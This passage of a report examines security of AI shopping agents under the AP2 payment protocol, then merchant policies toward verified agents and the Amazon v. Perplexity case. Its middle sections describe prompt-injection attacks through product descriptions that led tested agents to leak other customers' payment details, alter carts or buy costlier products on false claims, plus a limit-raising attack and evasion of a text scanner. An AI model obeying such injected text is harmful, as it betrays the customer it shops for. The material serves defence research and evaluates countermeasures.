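The usual method is *prompt injection*, changing what an agent does by placing text in content it reads. The AI model reads Maya's instructions and the shop's product descriptions together, so it may follow instructions written in a description. The attacker needs no private key, and on a marketplace any seller who can write a product description can try it.

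### The first attacks on AP2

*Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) described the first published prompt-injection attacks on AP2. The researchers built a shopping system from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

In one attack, a merchant hid commands in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials, while no irrelevant product came first in ten trials with honest listings. In six of the attack trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's requirements, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the promoted shoes partly fitted the request, so the hidden command may have mattered less.

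In the second attack, a dishonest customer typed requests designed to extract other customers' data. The system revealed this data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more.

With only ten trials, the true rate of data leaks could plausibly lie between 6% and 51%. The researchers also used one model, one shopping task and handwritten prompts, and they tested no defence. They counted the ranking attack as a success if the promoted product came first, so a customer who read the list could still have chosen another pair.

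### Three attacks through product descriptions

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues tested a wider set of attacks on version 0.2.0 of AP2's own sample software. They assumed that the customer, the shopping agent, the credential provider and the payment processor were honest. The attacker was a merchant that had a verified identity and could write anything in its product descriptions.

The attacks fall into three families. A *Vault Whisper* makes the agent request another customer's payment methods from the credential provider. A *Branded Whisper* corrupts the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or changing who receives the money. A *Selection Whisper* uses a false claim about a product, for example about its availability, to make the agent choose a more expensive one.

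| Attack | What counted as a success | Successes | Rate | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent received another customer's payment details | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart did not match the listing | 28 of 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Selection Whisper | The agent recommended the more expensive product | 66 of 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

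Software scored the first two attacks from the agent's actions, so a reply that only mentioned another customer did not count as a leak. The paper describes the cart test once as a mismatch with the listing and once as a mismatch with the customer's request. For Selection Whisper, a program identified the recommended product from each reply. Searching for the promoted product's name would have failed, because an agent often names a product when rejecting it. The program's scores agreed closely with those of independent annotators.

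The three rates are not directly comparable. The first two come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents, and the third from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time. Its success rate also counts recommendations, and a customer who was present could still refuse the purchase.

The researchers improved the wording of the attacks over three rounds. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The published rates therefore reflect an attacker who keeps refining the wording, and a first attempt would probably succeed less often.

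### How much the model matters

Selection Whisper worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They also tested one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Company | Selection Whisper success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
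| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

Google's more capable Pro models were no safer. The attack succeeded 61.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model could finish its replies. At first, a length limit had cut them off before they named a product, which made the model appear to resist every attempt.

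Claude Opus 5 instead responded to the false claim by declining to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asking the merchant about availability or proposing a third product. A model can therefore treat a seller's claim as something to check. But the signature on Maya's order identifies only the operator, so shop.example can't use it to tell whether the agent runs on a model that resists false claims.

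The attack doesn't depend on AP2 either. It succeeded in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials on two unrelated agent systems. Without the false claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of its 30 trials.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected their strongest false claim in all eight trials when they pasted the text into the chat, but followed the claim in all twelve trials when it fetched the same text from a web page. A page with the same products but no false claim never changed its recommendation. The samples are small, but the difference matters because shopping agents normally read product descriptions by fetching them.

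### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than a command

Vault Whisper and most Branded Whisper attacks give the agent a command. There is no legitimate reason for a product description to do that, so AI companies can train models to distrust commands in the content the models read.

A statement that a shoe is out of stock contains no command for the model to refuse. Maya's agent has to read descriptions to learn which sizes are available and which shoe has replaced an old one, so it couldn't shop if it ignored every factual claim from a seller. If it accepts a false claim, it can make the wrong purchase even when the rest of its reasoning is correct.

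The tests suggest that this difference matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed commands to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but acted on false claims in 9 of 32 (28%). The comparison is approximate because the two sets of scenarios were different. xAI's Grok models obeyed the commands in more than half of the 90 scenarios.

A text filter has the same problem as the model. It can search for commands, but a false statement about stock may have the same wording as a true one. To tell them apart, the agent needs another source, such as the shop's live inventory, which helps only if the dishonest seller doesn't also control it.

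### Why the cart passes every check

Suppose shop.example is a marketplace where sellers write their own descriptions. Maya's mandate lets her agent buy either the blue or the grey pair in size 10 for up to $120. This afternoon the blue pair costs $89 and the grey pair $119. The seller of the grey pair falsely claims that the blue pair is no longer available, and the agent buys the grey pair.

The grey pair is a real product sold at its displayed price, and the cart's total is correct. Maya's mandate lists that pair, and the payment goes to shop.example. The seller changed the agent's reason for choosing it, and no signed document records that reason.

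Louck and colleagues took 68 carts from successful Selection Whispers and compared their payees, items, prices and totals with the listings. These *structural checks* rejected none of them. A stricter comparison would not help, because the carts matched the listings.

If Maya complained, the signed records would support the shop. To prove that the seller misled her agent, she would need a copy of the page as the agent saw it.

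### What the $120 limit prevents

AP2 is designed to limit the damage from prompt injection through a mandate's constraints, not to prevent the injection. This is sensible because a spending limit applies however persuasive the attack was.

Louck and colleagues tested it with the two constraints that AP2's sample agent for absent customers fills in, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. They applied both to successful attacks on 27 models:

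| What the attack changed | Successful attacks | Result with AP2's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| The price | 534 | A maximum equal to the displayed price stopped all of them |
| The items, with an extra one added at no change in the total | 597 | The maximum stopped none |
| The product, with a more expensive one chosen | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous budget would allow them |

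The amount check performed so well on altered prices because the researchers set the maximum at the displayed price of $349, and the attack raised the price to $401.35. Maya's $120 limit leaves more room, so an attack could raise the total for her $89 pair to $115 without exceeding it. Her list of acceptable items would still block an extra product.

In the example with the grey pair, Maya loses $30 compared with the blue pair she could have had. If the shoes were worthless and she couldn't return them, she would lose the whole $119. AP2's limit holds, but she can still lose up to the full amount she authorised.

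The limit also applies to each customer separately. If the false claim cost 10,000 customers $30 each, the seller would take in an extra $300,000 without exceeding anyone's limit.

### Raising the limit before the customer signs

An attacker can also interfere with the limit itself. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed AP2 version 0.2 on their own test system and found 48 threats, eight of which they rated as high risk. In one demonstration, a customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. Part of the agent compares the draft mandate with the customer's request, but a software update has changed its instructions so that it accepts differences that seem justified. The attack then proceeds as follows:

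1. The merchant's terms give a plausible reason to authorise more than $50 and to leave the payee open.
2. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, and the agent's software copies this into the draft mandate.
3. The part of the agent that should object accepts the merchant's explanation.
4. The customer sees a maximum of $80, described as spare room for the checkout, and approves it.
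5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The approval screen hides nothing, and the customer's side does sign an $80 limit. The attack depends on the faulty update, so it would fail against an agent that still used the original instructions.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface, where the customer approves the mandate, show the exact maximum and point out when the mandate does not restrict the payee. It should also refuse a maximum above the customer's stated limit. For Maya, that check requires a reliable record of her original $120 limit, which she could type into a field that ordinary software reads directly. If the AI model supplied the number, an attack could change it before the comparison.

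### The lookup that happens before any mandate

Vault Whisper happens even earlier. In AP2's example purchase with the customer present, the agent fetches her payment options before it drafts the mandates, so there is not yet a $120 limit to check.

In the sample software, the agent looks up payment methods by sending an email address. A misleading product description can make Maya's agent send her neighbour Tom's email address as well. The agent then receives a label for Tom's card, such as its brand and last four digits. The label isn't enough to charge the card, but it is private, and the agent might pass it on to the merchant.

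AP2's security guidance covers a different event, the theft of a payment credential after its release to a merchant, but its main specification makes the credential provider responsible for verifying that an agent may access a credential. A provider that checked whether the requested account belonged to the logged-in customer would refuse to reveal Tom's card. The 90% success rate therefore reflects a weakness in the sample provider as well as a misled agent.

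### How A-VIP responds

Louck and colleagues designed a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks work on the lookup, the cart and the amount, so they don't require judging whether a product description is honest.

For the lookup, A-VIP stops the agent from naming a customer at all:

1. The agent sends the credential provider its session identifier, a hash of the cart and the merchant's identity.
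2. The provider determines the customer from the login and returns a single-use token that doesn't reveal who the customer is.
3. The agent passes the token to the merchant.
4. The merchant's payment processor presents the token with the signed cart. The provider checks the merchant, the cart and the expiry time, and confirms that nobody has used the token before.

A product description could still tell the agent to look up Tom, but the request no longer has a field for his email address. The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a system, on a small version with three users and three merchants. It found no way to leak another customer's payment details, assuming the cryptography works. Both the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor have to change their software, and customers remain exposed at merchants that haven't switched.

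The agent's software records each product and price when the merchant displays it. A-VIP later compares the signed cart with this record. It rejects a changed price, an item the merchant never displayed, a wrong total, too many items or an unexpected payee. Tax and shipping can appear as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the customer authorised them.

These cart checks rejected all seven kinds of corrupted cart in the tests. Louck and colleagues report no false alarms, but they measured this on only 68 carts that matched their listings, and otherwise argue from the simplicity of the checks. A busy shop might still notice some rejections. If a sale ended between browsing and checkout, the correct new price would no longer match the record, and the agent would have to view the product again.

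### What A-VIP can only ask the customer

A-VIP can't block a Selection Whisper because the resulting cart is consistent with the listing, so it uses the extra cost as a warning sign. If the customer gave no budget, A-VIP finds the cheapest product that meets the request and requires confirmation before the agent buys a more expensive one.

This rule flagged all 68 carts from the successful attacks. It also interrupted honest purchases. The researchers tried 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice:

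| Customer's request | Honest purchases | Extra confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| No budget stated | 16 | 16 |
| Budget stated | 8 | 0 |

Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing protection. That is true for purchases above the budget, but not for Maya's shoes. She stated a limit of $120, so A-VIP would let the agent buy the $119 grey pair without asking her. If she had stated no limit, A-VIP would have asked her to confirm the extra $30.

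When Maya is present, an operator could avoid this trade-off by showing her the cheaper match on the screen where she already approves the cart, so she needs no extra prompt. When she is away, the operator has to choose between interrupting her and accepting the agent's choice.

Even when A-VIP prompts Maya, she might approve the purchase without reading the question. The rule also misses a deceptive product that is the cheapest match, and an unwanted accessory sold as part of a single product.

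A-VIP has a secondary text scanner that looks for commands in product descriptions. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary carts, but wrongly blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts (12%) in a test with unusual material such as technical documentation and policies in several languages. Attackers who could see the scanner's verdicts rewrote their commands and evaded it with 79% of the Branded commands and 17% of the Vault commands, so an operator should not rely on the scanner alone.

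Running all the checks takes about 20 milliseconds of computing time for a typical purchase and requires no extra calls to an AI model. Customers would notice the added confirmations far more than the delay.

### Independent evidence and Google's response

A-VIP's designers tested it themselves and have published the software, the 1,544 test scenarios and the models' original replies, so other researchers can repeat the scoring or run the attacks on newer models. Aviv and colleagues, who analysed AP2 separately and did not test A-VIP, also found that valid mandates can record something the customer did not intend.

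Louck and colleagues reported the Vault Whisper leak to Google's bug-reporting programme. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but another problem had to be solved first. When the researchers published their paper, the attack still worked on the current sample software, and Google was still reviewing their findings about false product claims.

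## How merchants decide what a verified agent may do

A merchant needs more than a valid signature to decide what an agent may do. An operator that copies shop.example's whole catalogue can sign its requests as correctly as agent.example signs Maya's order. The signature lets the shop identify the agent and apply a policy to it. To choose that policy, the shop can consider whether a card network has approved the agent, how the operator and the customer have behaved before, what the agent is requesting, and who will pay if the order goes wrong.

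### What a card network's approval shows

A key in Visa's or Mastercard's directory belongs to an operator that the network has approved. Mastercard's merchant guide gives two criteria for approval: confirming the customer's identity and getting explicit authorisation. Both concern how the operator normally works. The network doesn't examine Maya's order when it approves agent.example, which may happen months before she shops.

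Lohe and Allen, who announced Cloudflare's work with both networks, give no criteria for admitting or removing an agent. A merchant can't tell from their account whether a run of fraudulent orders would end an agent's registration, or how soon. A network could remove an agent by deleting its key from the directory.

Lohe and Allen also describe a planned Cloudflare rule that a merchant could switch on to let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass its other bot and firewall rules. The rule relies on the networks' lists and adds no separate check of an operator's conduct. It would also let a thief with a registered agent's key send harmful requests that the firewall might otherwise block, such as ones that contain commands for the shop's database. A merchant would be safer exempting registered agents from the bot filter but not from the firewall.

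### The operator's record

For each operator's web address, a shop can record the number of orders, disputes, returns and abandoned carts, as well as the pages fetched per purchase. The IETF working group left reputation out of Web Bot Auth, so shops have to build these records themselves or rely on another company's.

A merchant can learn little from an agent's short record, even if it contains no disputes. If agent.example has placed 30 orders without a dispute, its true dispute rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. After 300 orders without a dispute, the plausible maximum falls to 1%. Customers may also take weeks to dispute a purchase, so the merchant shouldn't count the newest orders yet.

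The record also combines different customers. If agent.example signs for 5,000 people with one key and one of them uses stolen cards, the shop sees the fraud under the operator's name. The shop should therefore judge the operator by its rate of disputes and deal with the dishonest customer through that customer's account.

A shop can give a new operator a small privilege and extend it as the operator builds a record. For example, shop.example could let a new operator's agents skip its bot puzzle for up to ten orders a week, each worth at most $150. Any further orders would go through the same checks as unsigned ones. The shop risks at most $1,500 a week on that privilege. But a fraudster could register 100 domains and get the privilege for each, raising the risk to $150,000 a week, so the shop also needs a limit for all new operators combined.

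### The customer's account and the shop's own state

If the agent sends a signed customer object, the shop can match the order to Maya's account. An order in her usual size to an address she has used for four years carries less risk than a first order to a new address. However, this history describes Maya, not the agent, and a stranger who gets into her account would also benefit from it, so the shop should look for departures from her usual pattern.

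The shop also has to check its own prices, stock and policies at the moment it acts. Sfiris built software for this check and tested it on seven actions that were valid until a relevant condition changed, such as the price, the stock, the return policy or the customer's spending authority. In all seven cases the software required a new decision before continuing. When Sfiris disabled individual safeguards in five further tests, the predicted failure appeared each time. Sfiris designed both the software and the artificial test cases, so the results show that the checks work as intended, but not how often a real shop would need them.

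### Who pays when an order goes wrong

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant, which is called a *chargeback*. If a thief used the card online, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the issuer authenticated the cardholder during the purchase. These rules don't clearly cover an agent's mistake, because Maya may have authorised the agent but not the shoes it chose.

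*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, reports that card networks now have rules on purchases by agents. But Birch noted that the networks had not settled who pays for an incorrect purchase. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a dispute may depend on what the agent saw and accepted, and that the agent may hold the only record of the terms on the page. The shop can strengthen its case by saving the page it served, or by signing the cart as AP2 requires.

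Until the rules are clearer, a cautious merchant can assume that it will lose. Suppose the $119 shoes cost shop.example $95 to buy and deliver, leaving a profit of $24. If the customer wins a dispute, the shop loses the $95 and pays a $20 fee. It gains on average from accepting such orders only if the chance of losing a dispute, p, is below this limit:

```
p  <  profit / (profit + loss)
   =  24 / (24 + 115)
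   =  17%
```

The practical limit is far lower, because card networks penalise merchants with many disputes. If the issuer bore the loss instead, the shop would have much less reason to refuse a doubtful order. An easy return policy also helps, because taking back an unworn pair costs the shop less than losing both the shoes and the payment.

### A policy for shop.example

The table below applies this evidence to four senders. "Unknown" means the operator has a valid Web Bot Auth signature but no history with the shop. "Approved" means Visa or Mastercard has registered the agent. The last column covers paid orders that the shop hasn't yet sent.

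| Sender | Browse | Add to cart | Buy for $119 | Change the delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Allow, with ordinary speed limits | Allow, but don't reserve stock | Allow after the usual bot and fraud checks | Ask the customer to confirm |
| Signed but unknown | Allow, with a limit for each operator | Allow, but don't reserve stock | Skip the bot puzzle for a few orders, but keep the fraud checks | Ask the customer to confirm |
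| Approved | Allow, with a higher limit | Reserve one pair for ten minutes | Allow if the payment token and signed order match | Ask the customer to confirm |
| Approved, with a customer mandate | Same as approved | Same as approved | Allow without asking the customer again if the mandate matches | Ask the customer to confirm, unless the mandate covers the new address |

For browsing, a shop needs to limit only unusual volumes of unsigned requests, because most unsigned visitors are ordinary shoppers and a single page view uses few resources. A signature from an unknown operator lets the shop count that operator's requests even if they come from many IP addresses, and slow them down without affecting anyone else. An approved agent is more likely to buy something, so it can have a higher limit, but it still needs one because approval doesn't prevent it from copying the catalogue. A mandate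 is irrelevant to browsing, since permission to buy shoes doesn't determine how many pages an agent may fetch.

**Adding to the cart.** Filling a cart does little harm unless it keeps stock from other customers, as Muse reportedly did at The RealReal. Unsigned visitors and unknown operators can therefore fill carts but not reserve the contents. The shop can let an approved agent reserve items briefly, because the shop can report abuse to the card network. A mandate doesn't justify a longer reservation. Maya's mandate is valid until midnight, so her agent could hold a pair all day while it waited for a lower price.

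A shop can't refuse all unsigned orders without turning away human customers, and most agent orders on Forter's network come through ordinary pages, so it should apply its usual checks to unsigned orders. An unknown operator that signs its requests has no record yet, so it gets the small starting privilege. The shop shouldn't treat that operator worse than an unsigned sender, or the operator would stop signing.

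For an approved agent, the shop checks that the signature covers the order and that the payment token is valid for this shop and amount. Those checks are probably enough for a $119 order, but the shop might ask the customer to confirm a $1,500 one. If the agent also has a mandate, the shop checks the cart against it and records that the mandate has been used, while a payment company checks the $120 limit. The shop then doesn't need to ask Maya to confirm the order. The mandate also gives the shop better evidence in a dispute, though the agent may still have relied on a false product description.

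A thief who changes the delivery address on a paid order gets the shoes at Maya's expense. An unsigned request might come from someone who has stolen her password, so the shop should send a code to the phone number or email address it already has. A signature doesn't show that Maya wants the change, whether the agent's operator is unknown or approved. Even an approved operator's agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page. Maya's mandate lists shops, shoes, a payee and an amount, but no address, so it doesn't authorise the change either. If a mandate did list addresses, the shop could accept a change to one of them.

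Other shops would reasonably fill in the table differently. A seller of limited-edition trainers might let only approved agents use a cart, and a shop can refuse agents altogether.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop that refuses an agent may be refusing something its own customer asked for. For example, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can find products and start purchases through a customer's Amazon account. Customers had given the assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not.

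Amazon first contacted Perplexity in November 2024 about an earlier feature that bought goods through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, and then broke the agreement. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent.

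Amazon argued that Perplexity had disguised automated activity as human browsing and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

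In March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban pending the outcome of the case, because Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr (2026) gives this history). The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity's appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026).

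On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers analyse the screenshots and return instructions.
3. The customer's browser carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

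Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the customer was the person who accessed Amazon. The court was also reluctant to read the law in a way that could make customers criminals for using an AI browser.

The ruling therefore depended on who had accessed Amazon, and did not establish that a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not decide how the law applies to agents that contact a shop from the operator's own servers, as many do. It also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

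A contract claim can succeed even if a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's hacking argument, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear its case, according to FindLaw. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left the August decision in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals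 court. If the facts about Comet turn out to differ from those the court relied on, the legal answer could change.

### Would signed requests have prevented the dispute?

Signing would have settled Amazon's complaint that Comet hid its identity, but it probably would not have ended the dispute. Perplexity already had a way to identify its assistant but, according to Ropes & Gray, declined to use a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A signature would have made that name hard for impostors to forge, but forgery was not the problem here.

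Amazon has also blocked software that identifies itself. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well. An operator that expects a shop to block its agent has little reason to sign the agent's requests.

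Amazon's spokesperson said of Muse that agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, and compared them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. Signing requests meets the first demand but not the second. A mandate wouldn't have met the second either, because it records the customer's consent, and Amazon objected that it hadn't given its own.

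Signing Comet's requests would also have been awkward, because they come from the customer's computer. If every copy of the browser contained Perplexity's private key, anyone could extract it. Perplexity would have had to sign each request on its own servers or give each browser its own key. Signing on its servers might have given Amazon evidence that Perplexity took part in every request, although the court looked at whose computer contacted Amazon.

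### How ready merchants are

Many shops still refuse agents that identify themselves, and few publish enough information for an agent to be sure of the full price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues measured both in a benchmark published in October 2026. Most earlier tests kept the websites fixed and compared agents. This one keeps the task fixed and compares merchants on three questions:

- **Can the agent get in?** The researchers tried a simple program that gave its name, an automated browser that gave its name, and an ordinary browser with an AI assistant and a person approving each step. The first two never disguised themselves or bypassed a barrier.
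- **Can it decide?** They checked whether the shop's pages settle each of the customer's conditions, such as the total cost or the return terms. If a page gave the price of Maya's shoes as $112 but not the delivery charge, an agent couldn't tell whether they cost less than $120.
- **Could anyone prove what it agreed to?** They assessed what evidence of the terms would remain after a purchase.

A readiness score combines twenty measurements. The researchers report how much of the score they could measure, because a shop that blocks the test leaves some measurements missing. Suppose they could measure 60% of a shop's score, and the shop passed 90% of that part. Its full score could be anywhere from 54%, if it failed everything else, to 94%, if it passed everything else. The researchers don't rank shops when they have too little evidence.

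The pilot study produced these results:

| What the researchers tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | 4 large merchants | 3 refused the self-identified visitors at their offer pages |
| Whether the offer met the customer's conditions | The same 4 | Confirmed at none |
| Access to the home page | 555 sites | 105 (18.9%) were unreadable to both self-identified visitors |
| Enough evidence for a ranking | 330 merchants with online stores | 115 (35%) |
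| Whether an agent could work out the full cost | The same 330 | Possible at 18 |

Home pages were unreadable at 29% of the retail sites and 43% of the travel sites, but only 8% of the sports and venue sites. The shops with enough evidence to be ranked had a median score of 89 to 90. This median excludes the sites that shut the visitors out, so it doesn't show that the typical shop is nearly ready.

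The self-identified visitors gave a name but, as described, no signature, so these refusals don't show how the same sites would treat a signed agent. The sample came from the published client lists of two payment processors. The researchers haven't tested whether a high score leads to more sales or fewer disputes. Still, the cost result shows a problem that signatures can't solve. A shop could verify Maya's agent and still lose the sale because the agent can't find the delivery charge.

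### Do approved lists create gatekeepers?

If shops admit only agents on a few approved lists, the companies that keep those lists can decide which agents are able to compete. With few published criteria, a rejected operator would find it hard to challenge the decision. A developer whose agent pays by bank transfer or stablecoin may have no reason to deal with a card network. Content delivery networks have similar power through their default settings. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that one large network's default for new domains is now to block bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements.

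Web Bot Auth lets any domain publish keys, so the developer of smallbot.example can identify its agent to shops without a card network's approval. A shop can still recognise the agent and turn it away. If a merchant allows only registered agents and blocks all other automation, an unregistered agent is blocked even if its developer has published a key.

The danger therefore depends mostly on how shops treat unknown operators. Card networks could help by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for removals and hearing appeals. Shops can also use their own evidence to give an operator more privileges. If smallbot.example completed 300 orders without a dispute, shop.example could give it the same privileges as an approved agent, even if no card network had registered it.
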